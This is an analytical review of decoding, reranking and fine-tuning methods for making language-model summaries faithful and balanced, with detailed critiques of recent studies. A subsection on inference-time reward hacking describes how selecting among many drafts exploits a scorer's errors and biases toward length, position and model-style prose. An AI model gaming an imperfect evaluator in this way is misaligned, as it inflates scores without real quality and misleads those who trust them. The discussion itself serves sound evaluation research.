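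Researchers still use context-aware decoding, the 2023 method, as a baseline for summaries. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) tests a rival method on 500 CNN/DailyMail articles with Llama 2 and reports significant improvements for both the base and the chat model. However, it lists α = 1 for context-aware decoding, the strength Shi and colleagues used for contradictory documents, whereas they used 0.5 for summaries. If the summary test used the higher value, it may have understated how well context-aware decoding performs.

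*PrefixNLI* (2025) did use 0.5, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For the pass without the source, the researchers replaced the document with the words "Text omitted" and kept the instruction to summarise accurately. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) raises the probability of words that the source supports, using their relevance to the source and the model's attention at each step. The paper compares this method with context-aware decoding and two adaptive variants on both news collections.

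Good evidence therefore shows that contrasting the two passes can improve faithfulness in older models, but the recent tests use small or ageing models and mostly news. They also don't show how the method affects tone. Favouring words that the source makes likely could preserve or exaggerate a buyer's praise.

The extra computation is modest for long sources because the second pass leaves the source out. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) gives the computation as proportional to 2y + 2x + c instead of y + x + c, where y, x and c are the lengths of the draft, the question and the source. For a 200-token draft, a 20-token question and a 2,000-token source, that is about 10% more. If the source is a 300-token review, it is about 42% more.

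### Who can use these methods

Context-aware decoding and Self-Debias Decoding need the probabilities of all candidate words from two passes, and a way to change them before the model picks a word. Forced Balanced Coverage and Rejection Sampling need the same kind of control over a single pass. Mirostat needs the probability of each chosen word and a new temperature at every step. Many commercial services offer none of this, or reveal the probabilities of only a few top candidates, so these methods are practical mainly for models developers can run themselves.

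Weighted Token Decoding is a partial exception, since a service can accept a fixed list of word weights without revealing the model's probabilities. The Local-Explanation Guard doesn't need probabilities in principle, but it must be able to interrupt the model, discard a token and continue from the same place.

A simpler alternative is to generate several texts and discard the biased ones. Schick and colleagues dismissed this as inefficient and as no help with a model that always produces biased text. But it works with any service that returns finished text.

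## Generating several summaries and choosing the best

In output reranking, a model writes several drafts, choosing its words partly at random so that the drafts differ. A scorer, usually another language model, then rates every draft for coverage and faithfulness. A program combines the two ratings and keeps the draft with the highest total.

### The effect of the weights

The choice depends on how much each rating counts. With a weight w for coverage, the total is

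$$\text{total} = w \times \text{coverage} + (1 - w) \times \text{faithfulness}$$

Suppose a model has written three drafts about the tablet review. Draft A covers most of the praise and most of the faults, but it also reports a cracked screen and a late delivery, which the buyer never mentioned. Draft B says almost nothing false but leaves out the battery and the storage. Draft C falls between them on both counts. With invented scores, the totals look like this:

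| Draft | Coverage | Faithfulness | Total, w = 0.3 | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 | **0.74** |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | **0.81** | **0.75** | 0.69 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Draft B scores highest when the weight on coverage is below 0.6, and Draft A does above that. Draft C never scores highest, although some readers would prefer it to both. A shop that worries most about false claims would set a low weight on coverage and so publish more summaries that leave out real faults.

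### Can a scorer recognise the better summary?

Ri and colleagues used both ratings to select drafts but do not report how much weight they gave each. Before choosing a scorer, they tested which metrics could be used to distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

*Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) compared 11 models on summarising one side of a political argument. The model reads opinion pieces from the left and the right on the same topic, about five per side, and describes one side's view in a single sentence. All 11 models struggled to stay faithful to the intended side.

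Ri and colleagues measure coverage and faithfulness by counting key points. Coverage is the share of a side's key points that the summary includes. Faithfulness is the share of the summary's key points that belong to that side. If the left makes five points and a summary of its views includes two of them plus one from the right, coverage is 40% and faithfulness is 67%. The point from the right counts as an error even though it appears in the input text.

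For the metric test, five graduate students highlighted the main points in 50 documents, and a model rewrote each highlight as a short statement. The researchers then built summaries from chosen mixtures of true and false points, where the false points came from the opposing side or reversed a true point. This produced 370 article-summary pairs with known scores.

The table gives each metric's rank correlation with the true scores and how often it picked the better of two summaries of the same article. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

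| Metric | How it works | Correlation | Picks the better summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *For coverage* | | | |
| LLM-Coverage | Mistral-7B gives a rating from 1 to 5 | 0.71 | 73.9% |
| BERTScore, recall | Looks for the source's words in the summary, by meaning | 0.53 | 81.5% |
| ROUGE-L, recall | Looks for the source's word sequences in the summary | 0.47 | 78.0% |
| BLEURT | A trained model rates similarity | 0.09 | 53.0% |
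| *For faithfulness* | | | |
| LLM-Faithfulness | Mistral-7B gives a rating from 1 to 5 | 0.71 | 53.7% |
| AlignScore | A trained model checks whether the source supports the summary | 0.65 | 77.3% |
| UniEval | A trained model rates consistency | 0.63 | 76.8% |
| MiniCheck | A trained model checks statements against the source | 0.58 | 74.7% |
| BERTScore, precision | Looks for the summary's words in the source, by meaning | 0.37 | 65.5% |
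| ROUGE-L, precision | Looks for the summary's word sequences in the source | 0.33 | 71.4% |
| FineSurE | A language model looks for errors passage by passage | 0.08 | 21.6% |
| SummaC | A trained model looks for contradictions | −0.02 | 31.5% |

Ri and colleagues conclude that traditional metrics such as ROUGE and BERTScore underperform. For coverage, the correlations support this, but both metrics beat the language model in the last column. That column matters more for reranking, which always compares drafts of the same text.

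The gap between the two columns is widest for LLM-Faithfulness. A scale with only five values produces many ties, and the test probably counts ties as failures, since some raters with clearly positive correlations score far below 50%. Ties also give a reranking program no basis for choosing between the tied summaries.

Ri and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B to score summaries for reranking because they were using Mistral-7B to evaluate the results. Qwen's coverage rating identified the better summary 74.9% of the time, but its faithfulness rating did so only 51.9% of the time, which is close to guessing. The faithfulness rating was better at predicting which summary had higher coverage (67.1%), because its prompt reserves the top mark for summaries that include all the main arguments. Both ratings therefore mostly rewarded coverage.

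### Six methods on one task

Llama-3.1-8B wrote all the summaries, and Ri and colleagues compared six ways of using it:

- Zero-shot prompting makes one plain request.
- In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its own summary three times.
- In multi-agent debate, three copies of the model revise their summaries over three rounds after reading one another's.
- PINE changes the model's attention so that the chosen side's articles get equal treatment wherever they stand in the input, and more weight than the rest.
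- Reranking keeps the best of nine drafts.
- DPO with reranking trains the model to favour its own higher-scoring drafts, using 1,716 pairs of left and right articles.

The researchers tested all six methods on 200 inputs from 100 further pairs, using Mistral-7B to rate coverage and AlignScore to measure faithfulness. The DPO model did best, scoring 0.59 higher than zero-shot prompting on the five-point coverage scale and 0.081 higher on the faithfulness scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The paper describes these gains as about 12% and 8%, which are percentages of the maximum score rather than relative improvements. Reranking came second on both measures. Self-Refine raised coverage slightly but lowered faithfulness, as did debate and PINE.

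The coverage scores favour the two reranking methods because the researchers used the same coverage prompt to select drafts and to evaluate them, though with a different model. Their human evaluation avoids this problem. Four political science students marked the key points in documents and summaries, producing about 75 annotated summaries per method. Coverage was 43.7% for the DPO model, 41.0% for reranking and apparently 34.7% for zero-shot prompting. Faithfulness was 72.4%, 67.3% and 64.2% respectively. The prompting methods improved coverage but not faithfulness, and PINE improved neither.

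The average number of key points per summary shows where the gains came from.

| Method | Included | Omitted | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Self-Refine | 1.41 | 2.91 | 0.79 |
| Debate | 1.37 | 2.97 | 0.74 |
| PINE | 1.21 | 3.24 | 0.71 |
| Reranking | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| DPO with reranking | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

Reranking added 0.21 correct points per summary but removed only 0.03 unsupported ones. Its faithfulness score rose mainly because the summaries contained more correct points and almost the same number of errors. This result is expected when a scorer recognises coverage much better than faithfulness.

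The human results are also imprecise. The number of included points has a standard deviation of about 0.9, so with 75 summaries per method, the standard error of a difference between two methods is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9^2 + 0.9^2}{75}} \approx 0.15$$

Reranking's gain of 0.21 could therefore be due to chance, while the DPO model's gain of 0.38 probably is not. Every method summarised the same documents, so a paired comparison might be more precise. The automatic results on 200 inputs also show a gain from reranking, so the gain is likely to be real.

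Neither length nor copying explains the gains. The reranked summaries were about 9% shorter than the zero-shot ones and reused shorter stretches of the source, while PINE's summaries copied the most from it.

Even the best method made serious errors. In one of the paper's examples, the DPO model's summary refers to Mitt Romney's "decision not to convict Donald Trump". Romney voted to convict in both impeachment trials. The zero-shot summary of the same articles correctly attributes the failure to convict to Republicans in general.

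### The cost of extra drafts

Reranking nine drafts takes 27 model calls, one to write each draft and two to rate it. Three rounds of debate among three copies of the model take nine calls, and three rounds of Self-Refine take about seven. Reranking might therefore have done better because it used more computation.

Ri and colleagues checked this by letting the prompting methods generate more text. They ran debates with up to nine copies of the model and nine rounds, and Self-Refine with up to 18 rounds. Both methods improved in coverage but not in faithfulness. With nine copies and at least four rounds (at least 36 generated texts), debate had slightly better coverage than the DPO model with three reranked drafts, but worse coverage than the DPO model with 18. Self-Refine never matched either version of the DPO model.

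The researchers also replaced the language model's ratings with the average of ROUGE recall and precision. This made both reranking and DPO worse, even though ROUGE recall had done well at picking the summary with better coverage. Including precision may be the reason, because ROUGE precision rewards copying and does poorly on coverage. Judging by the metric test, the obvious combination to try was ROUGE recall for coverage and AlignScore for faithfulness, but the paper doesn't report it.

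DPO moves much of the computation to training, which took two to three days on four A100 graphics processors. Generating a single draft with the trained model then takes no more computation than with the original.

### Does the result hold for other tasks and models?

Several features of the political task favour reranking. The articles for one side contained more than four key points on average, and the summary had to be a single sentence, so drafts could differ widely in how many points they included. Reranking would gain less if the summaries were longer. The typical error, attributing one side's argument to the other, has no counterpart in a summary of a single product review. A larger model might also avoid the 8-billion-parameter model's mistakes in every draft, which would leave a scorer with little to correct.

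Gains were smaller in tests on other material, with people judging the summaries. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 write three drafts and a model choose between them. Faithfulness and coverage each counted for 35% of the score, and coherence and concision for 15% each. Two doctoral students then rated summaries of scientific papers, scientific tables and how-to articles on a scale from 1 to 5.

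| Method | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.22 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Best of three drafts | 4.27 | 3.72 | 4.20 |

The chosen drafts were more concise and slightly less complete, and the difference in faithfulness was negligible. The setup may have limited the gain. The paper describes random sampling of drafts but also gives a temperature of 0 for all runs, which would have made the three drafts nearly identical.

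In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) tested a larger pool of 16 drafts on news articles. Their method, ConSUM, combines a check against the source with a measure of consensus, or how well a draft agrees with 64 further summaries by the same model. The idea is that details from the source will recur across these summaries more often than invented ones.

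The best weighting depended on both the dataset and the source check. With a check called FIZZ, a 75% weight on consensus worked best for CNN/DailyMail, while ignoring the source check worked best for XSum. With another check, FENICE, the best weight on consensus for XSum was 25%. A weight tuned on one kind of text may therefore be wrong for another.

Human raters scored summaries that BART, an older and much smaller model, wrote of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles. Factuality rose from 4.79 out of 5 without reranking to 4.87 with FENICE and consensus. It fell slightly with the other two methods, to 4.77 with FIZZ and consensus and 4.74 with consensus alone. The score without reranking was already close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement.

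These tests don't contradict Ri and colleagues, because the task, scorer, number of drafts and model all differed. But they make it unsafe to assume that the six-percentage-point gain in coverage would carry over to a larger model or to ordinary news. Repeating the political test with the same scorer and a range of drafting models would show how much the gain depends on the model.

### Drafts the model never writes

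Reranking can only choose from the drafts it has. If each draft includes a certain fact with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n drafts includes it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a fact appears in 20% of drafts, there is an 87% chance that at least one of nine drafts will include it. For a fact that appears in 1% of drafts, the chance is only 9%. Drafts by one model tend to resemble each other, so the true figures will usually be lower.

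A consensus score can make a shared fault worse. If a model tones down the buyer's complaints in 15 drafts out of 16, the one accurate draft gets a low score because it differs from the rest. Consensus helps against errors that vary from draft to draft, but not against a systematic slant, which recurs across drafts.

The best content may also be spread over several drafts. If one draft mentions the praise for the tablet's speed and another mentions the weak battery, choosing either draft loses one of these points. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) describes a method that splits the drafts into sentences, removes duplicates, and builds the summary from the sentences that score best against the source within a length limit. The summary can combine facts from different drafts, but it can't include a fact that all of them missed.

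None of these tests measured framing change. A program could label the tone of the source and of each draft, then discard any draft whose label differs from the source's. Whether this would help depends on how often a model's drafts of the same review differ in tone, which Alessa and colleagues could not measure because they generated only one summary per text with each method. A test would need one judge to select the drafts and another to evaluate the chosen summaries. If one judge did both, the measured rate of framing change would fall even where that judge had mislabelled a summary.

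### Rewarding the scorer's mistakes

The pool often contains a better draft than the one reranking chooses. Soetedjo and colleagues compared the score of the best draft in each pool with that of the draft their method chose. For Llama 3 on CNN/DailyMail, the FIZZ score was 25.0 without reranking and 31.1 when FENICE chose the draft, while the best drafts averaged 55.7. Part of that gap arises because picking the highest FIZZ score also favours drafts that FIZZ mistakenly scores too highly. Still, the gap suggests that a better scorer could improve results more than extra drafts would.

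Extra drafts can even do harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. If nine drafts all have a true quality of 0.70 and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest score will average about 0.85, although the chosen draft is no better than the others.

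In that example, reranking wastes effort but doesn't make the summaries worse. It lowers quality when the scorer's errors favour a particular fault. A scorer that rates confident wording as if it were accuracy might still pick a good summary from three drafts, where differences in accuracy affect the scores most, but among 100 drafts it may give the top score to the one that overstates the most.

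Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, the true quality of the chosen draft changes direction at most once as the number of drafts grows. If quality rises and then falls, there is a best number of drafts, which their algorithm HedgeTune estimates. The algorithm first needs reliable ratings of true quality for a sample of drafts. Another remedy is to choose a draft at random, with higher-scoring drafts more likely to be chosen, so that a single inflated score matters less.

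Ri and colleagues treated 18 drafts as an approximate upper limit for the DPO model. They evaluated that version only with automatic metrics, so they could have missed a decline in true quality.

Recent studies of language models as judges of summaries show which faults a scorer might reward. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 *Guardian* science articles and four judges choose the better summary in each pair. The judges chose the longer summary 74% of the time. This fell to 57% when the researchers forced all the summaries to about 10% of the article's length.

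Part of the 74% is justified, because a longer summary can contain more of the article. The remaining preference is harder to justify, since the winner and the loser then differed by only about one word on average. Drafts for reranking should therefore all have the same length limit, because a coverage score may otherwise simply select the longest.

Judges that had to pick one summary also changed their choice in 24% to 53% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order, picking the same position both times. Most judges favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. This preference was strongest in DeepSeek-V3.1. When the article came first, it chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second in both orders for 1%.

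This bias affects Yuan and Zhang's method because they give their judge all three drafts in one prompt. Ri and colleagues' scorer rates each draft separately, so the order of the drafts can't influence it. Comparing nine drafts in pairs, in both orders, would take 72 calls, while separate ratings would take 18.

Zarei and colleagues reduced order effects by letting judges answer "Equal" and having them analyse each summary before comparing the two. Together these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But the judges then picked the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29% of pairs, and mostly called the summaries equal. They were least consistent about informativeness, the criterion closest to coverage. The study has no human ratings, so it shows that the judges became more consistent but not whether they became more accurate.

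Judges may also prefer the way models write. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine small models (1 to 12 billion parameters) compare model-written summaries with human-written ones of similar length. The judges rarely chose the human summary, and nearly all of them preferred the model's version more strongly the more its wording differed from the human one.

Some of those choices may have been right, since people in Soetedjo and colleagues' evaluation gave the human-written CNN/DailyMail summaries the lowest marks for informativeness (3.32 out of 5, compared with 4.19 for BART's). But a scorer that gives higher scores to typical model prose could reject a draft that keeps the blunt or odd phrasing of a customer review.

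Fang and colleagues also found that presentation order influenced the judges more when the two summaries were similar. Drafts by one model on the same text are usually very similar, so a judge that reranks them through side-by-side comparisons is often making the kind of decision it is worst at.

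## Fine-tuning for faithful and balanced summaries

Fine-tuning aims to make a model's single draft better, whereas reranking requires extra drafts for every text. Ri and colleagues got their best results by combining the two, training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on its own reranked drafts. But the results of fine-tuning depend heavily on the training data, and in two 2026 studies a standard form of fine-tuning increased hallucination.

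### What each objective teaches

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs source texts paired with good summaries. For a source D and a summary with the words x_1 to x_T, training minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid D, x_{<t})$$

Fine-tuning on example summaries raises the probability of every word in them, so the model learns to imitate the examples. If an example summary of the tablet review mentions a cracked screen, training makes those words more probable too, although nothing in the review supports them.

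Unlikelihood training also uses bad examples. It needs summaries in which a person or a model has marked the unfaithful words. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, applied the SFT loss to faithful summaries with a weight of 1 − ε. For the set H of marked words in an unfaithful summary, they used

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\varepsilon \sum_{x \in H} \log\bigl(1 - p(x)\bigr)$$

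Minimising this makes the marked words less probable and ignores the rest of the faulty summary, most of which may be correct.

Gradient ascent, a simpler way to use the same marks, reverses the sign of the SFT loss for the marked words. It differs most from unlikelihood training once a word has become improbable. Gradient ascent pushes the word's raw score down with a force proportional to 1 − p, where p is the word's probability, while unlikelihood training uses a force proportional to p. At a probability of 0.01, these forces are 0.99 and 0.01, so gradient ascent keeps pushing hard on words that the model has almost stopped using. This probably explains why it destroyed the models' ability to write coherent text when Huang and colleagues gave the errors more weight.

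Task-vector negation needs a set of faithful summaries and a set of unfaithful ones. Developers fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, then subtract the original weights from each copy to get two "task vectors", τ_pos and τ_neg. The new weights are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\tau_{\text{pos}} - \varepsilon\,\tau_{\text{neg}}$$

Opposite changes to a weight in the two copies reinforce each other. When both copies made the same change to a weight, perhaps because both learned the format of a summary, only a fraction 1 − 2ε of the change remains, which is 40% at ε = 0.3 and zero at ε = 0.5. A high ε therefore also removes useful learning.

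DPO needs pairs of outputs for the same prompt, a preferred one (y_w) and a rejected one (y_l). It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the objective keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose the starting model is twice as likely to write the rejected summary as the preferred one, and after some training it is four times as likely to write the preferred summary as the rejected one. The margin m is then log 8, or about 2.08. With β = 0.5, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.30.

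DPO trains a model to reproduce whatever distinguishes preferred outputs from rejected ones, because its formula doesn't include the reason for each preference. The difference may be accuracy, but it may also be length, style or confidence.

### Imitating clinicians

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had models turn hospital notes into plain-language summaries for patients. Clinicians who did not know which model had written each summary counted the hallucinations, meaning details that the notes contradicted or did not support. For Llama-3.1-8B, two clinicians annotated every summary independently and resolved their disagreements.

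| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsupported details | Contradictions | Total | Consistency (out of 5) | Fluency (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no training | 21 | 8 | 29 | 4.08 | 4.05 |
| SFT on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 | 3.03 | 4.53 |
| Self-revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 | 3.85 | 4.58 |
| Self-revision with a detector | 17 | 5 | 22 | 4.13 | 4.53 |
| DPO on detector-guided revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 | 4.40 | 4.05 |

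Supervised fine-tuning on clinician-written summaries made the text more fluent but nearly doubled hallucinations, from 29 to 57. The whole increase came from unsupported details. Invented procedures rose from 2 to 11 and invented medications from 1 to 8.

The paper offers little explanation, but its instructions to annotators suggest one. According to the instructions, clinicians also use information from outside the hospital note when they write to patients, so they might correctly mention a drug recorded elsewhere in the file. A model given only the note can't learn where that drug came from, but it can learn that such summaries name drugs and then supply a plausible one.

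If this is right, the problem comes from mismatches between sources and summaries, and SFT on better-matched data should be safer. Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 remedy by Goyal and Durrett, who identified unsupported facts in the training summaries and excluded the words stating them from the loss.

Seethakantha and colleagues instead built preference pairs from the model's own summaries:

1. The model writes a summary of the note.
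2. A detector marks the parts that the note doesn't support.
3. The model revises those parts, and the detector checks the result again. This repeats until the detector finds nothing or the revisions reach a limit.
4. The original summary becomes the rejected output and the revised one the preferred output, and the researchers train the model on these pairs with DPO.

This requires no human labelling. The researchers tried two detectors. MedCat links medical terms in the note and summary to standard vocabularies. The other is a language model with instructions for finding errors, based on the MedAlign guidelines. The detector matters because when the model revised its summaries without one, the total was 31, slightly worse than with no revision.

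DPO on the MedCat revisions cut total errors to 15, about 48% below the untrained model, and the trained model needs no detector when it generates summaries. Consistency and relevance improved, and fluency stayed the same. The entire reduction in errors came from unsupported details, which fell from 21 to 7. Contradictions stayed at 8, more than half of the remaining errors, so a patient could still receive a summary that misstates something in the note.

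Counts like these vary by chance by roughly their square root, so the harm from SFT is clear, but the drop from 29 to 15 is only a little larger than chance would readily produce. The table also shows only the better detector for each method, which favours the remedies. In two smaller models, a single clinician's counts fell from 26 to 13 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 15 to 13 for Gemma-3-4B.

### Preferring confident answers

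DPO can also increase hallucination. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, using general questions and requests rather than summaries. They attribute it to people often preferring a fluent, confident answer to a correct one. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra" or give a polished sentence naming Sydney. If the annotator picks Sydney, DPO trains the model to prefer the false answer.

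Their method, F-DPO, adds a label to each answer: h = 0 if it is factual and h = 1 if it contains a hallucination. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is factual, the method swaps them. It then subtracts a penalty from the margin:

$$m_{\text{fact}} = m - \lambda\,(h_l - h_w)$$

After the swap, the bracket equals 1 when only the rejected answer is false and 0 otherwise. Ordinary DPO gives a pair less influence as the model learns to tell its two answers apart. In the earlier example, with a margin of 2.08 and β = 0.5, the pair's influence falls from 0.50 to 0.26. With λ = 100, the setting in the main experiment, its influence stays close to 1. The model therefore keeps learning from pairs that differ in accuracy long after other pairs have lost most of their influence.

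The researchers started from a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini label the answers. They also had a model insert errors into correct answers to create more false ones. The final set contained 45,000 pairs. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 10, and they counted any answer below 5 as a hallucination.

| Model | Untrained | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
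|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

"Untrained" here means without this extra training, but all seven models had already learned to follow instructions. Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate for five of them. Every rate is a multiple of 0.002, which suggests 500 test prompts. If so, only the increases for Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-2B are larger than chance would easily explain, and Qwen3-8B's rate fell by more than either of those rose. Standard DPO therefore has no consistent effect on accuracy.

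Swapping the mislabelled pairs alone lowered Qwen2-7B's rate from 0.238 to 0.176, about the same as before training. This supports the explanation that the mislabelled pairs caused the increase. The penalty alone lowered the rate to 0.150, and combining it with swapping lowered the rate to 0.082.

F-DPO did better than standard DPO on all seven models, but it left Gemma-2-2B worse than before training. The large gains also shrank on other questions. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general requests, most models already had few hallucinations and changed little, but Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 0.017 to 0.030. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B chose the one correct answer 58.5% of the time after F-DPO, compared with 50.0% before training and 47.2% after standard DPO.

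Part of the difference may come from using GPT-4o-mini both to label the training data and to score the results. The models may have learned its labelling tendencies, although its scores correlated well with human ratings (r = 0.8). In the paper's examples, it gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that complied with an illegal request and 9 to one that refused. Some of the measured drop in hallucination may therefore be a rise in refusals. Testing on summaries would avoid this problem, because their accuracy can be checked against the source, but Chaduvula and colleagues did not do this.

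### Training on marked errors

Huang and colleagues tested their methods on summaries. Four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarised news articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum and chat conversations from the SAMSum dataset. GPT-4o then marked every passage that the source didn't support, which produced 111,897 labelled summaries. On SAMSum, 83% of the summaries by the smallest model, Llama3.2-1b, contained an unsupported passage, compared with 30% for Llama3.1-8b.

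The researchers compared SFT on the faithful summaries alone with the three methods that use the errors. On SAMSum, they measured factual consistency with G-Eval, in which GPT-4o gives a rating from 1 to 5.

| Model | SFT on faithful summaries | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood training | Task-vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1b | 4.035 | 4.094 | 4.166 | 4.010 |
| SmolLM2-1.7b | 4.170 | 4.176 | 4.342 | 4.231 |
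| OLMo2-7b | 4.528 | 4.546 | 4.675 | 4.733 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 4.581 | 4.641 | 4.749 | 4.760 |

Unlikelihood training worked best for the two smaller models and task-vector negation for the two larger ones. The paper states that every method improved every model on this measure, but task-vector negation slightly lowered Llama3.2-1b's score. Unlikelihood training is the safer choice because it kept improving the summaries even when the errors had a weight of 0.7. The other two methods got worse as the weight rose, although SmolLM2 tolerated high weights in task-vector negation.

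GPT-4o marked the errors used in training and also supplied these scores, so the models may partly have learned to write what GPT-4o rates highly. AlignScore, which does not use GPT-4o, also rose for all four models with all three methods, so the improvement is probably real. A third measure, BARTScore, mostly fell. The researchers discount it because it is based on word probabilities, which the training is designed to lower.

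Huang and colleagues did not systematically check the marks against human judgement or compare their methods with DPO. Their main results also leave out the models before training, so the comparison shows what the marked errors add to SFT but not the overall effect of fine-tuning.

### Injected errors and small models

A developer can insert errors into good summaries instead of collecting a model's real errors. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) did this at JPMorgan Chase, for organisations that can't send documents to a large commercial model. They replaced names, numbers and other specific facts in a good summary with false ones, then reworded one or more sentences to add unsupported information. For DPO, they used the good summary as the preferred output and the damaged version as the rejected one.

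One study trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 and used GPT-4o to split each summary into single statements and check them against the source. It measured faithfulness as the share of statements that passed this check.

| Size of Qwen2.5 | Untrained | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

SFT slightly improved every model, so it does not always increase hallucination. DPO helped the two smallest models more, but at 3B and 7B it was no better than SFT. In every case, switching to the next larger model without fine-tuning raised faithfulness more than fine-tuning the smaller one. An organisation that can run the larger model should therefore try that first.

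The kind of damage also mattered. For the 0.5B model, replacing facts alone gave a score of 0.71, slightly below SFT. Adding unsupported information to a single sentence raised it to 0.77, while damaging half or more of the summary returned it to 0.71. Lakara and colleagues explain that heavily damaged summaries also differ in style, and the model may learn to recognise the style instead of the errors. Using three damaged versions for each good summary also did worse than using one.

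Huang and colleagues criticise injected errors because they often don't resemble the mistakes models make. The results for Qwen2.5 show that injected errors can still be useful if they are subtle. No study has compared injected and natural errors on the same model and texts.

### Fair coverage of several viewpoints

The methods so far all train for accuracy rather than coverage. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) present FairPO, a version of DPO that trains for even coverage. They tested it on summaries of about 50 words, each based on eight Amazon reviews with different ratings, 20 tweets from the political left, centre and right, or 30 tweets for and against a person or issue.

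An auxiliary model estimates how far the summary covers each document. Equal Coverage then measures how much the coverage of each viewpoint departs from the average:

$$\text{EC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |\bar{c}_k|$$

K is the number of viewpoints, and c̄_k is the average coverage of documents with viewpoint k minus the average coverage of all documents. EC is 0 when average coverage is the same for every viewpoint. Suppose a summary covers each of five positive reviews with probability 0.50 and each of three negative ones with probability 0.30. The overall average is 0.425, the two differences are 0.075 and −0.125, and EC is 0.10.

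To make a preference pair, the model first summarises the full set of documents. The program finds the viewpoints with the most and least coverage. It then removes a random 10% of the documents, once from the most-covered viewpoint and once from the least-covered one, and the model summarises each reduced set. The summary with the lowest EC of the three becomes the preferred output, and the one with the highest becomes the rejected output. Removing documents makes the three summaries differ in balance more than random sampling would.

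FairPO also adjusts the weights of the summaries during training. If the model has been underrepresenting negative reviews overall, a preferred summary that favours them gets more weight. This targets Coverage Parity, which measures whether the same viewpoint is consistently underrepresented across many summaries. Opposite leanings in different summaries cancel out in this measure, whereas EC counts both.

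These are the averages over the three datasets, where lower is better. The paper's figures appear to be multiplied by 100.

| Model | EC, untrained | EC, standard DPO | EC, FairPO | Parity, untrained | Parity, standard DPO | Parity, FairPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 5.14 | 4.72 | 4.53 | 1.30 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.12 | 4.39 | 4.04 | 1.57 | 1.03 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.11 | 4.46 | 4.15 | 1.35 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

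FairPO reduced the systematic leaning by 62% to 73%, but the unevenness of individual summaries by only 12% to 21%. A shop with thousands of product pages would benefit from the larger reduction, but a customer who reads one summary would notice at most the smaller one.

Three annotators compared 30 pairs of Amazon summaries and judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 pairs and standard DPO's fairer in 9. Li and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant under a bootstrap test, but a simple sign test gives p ≈ 0.12, so the human evidence is suggestive at best.

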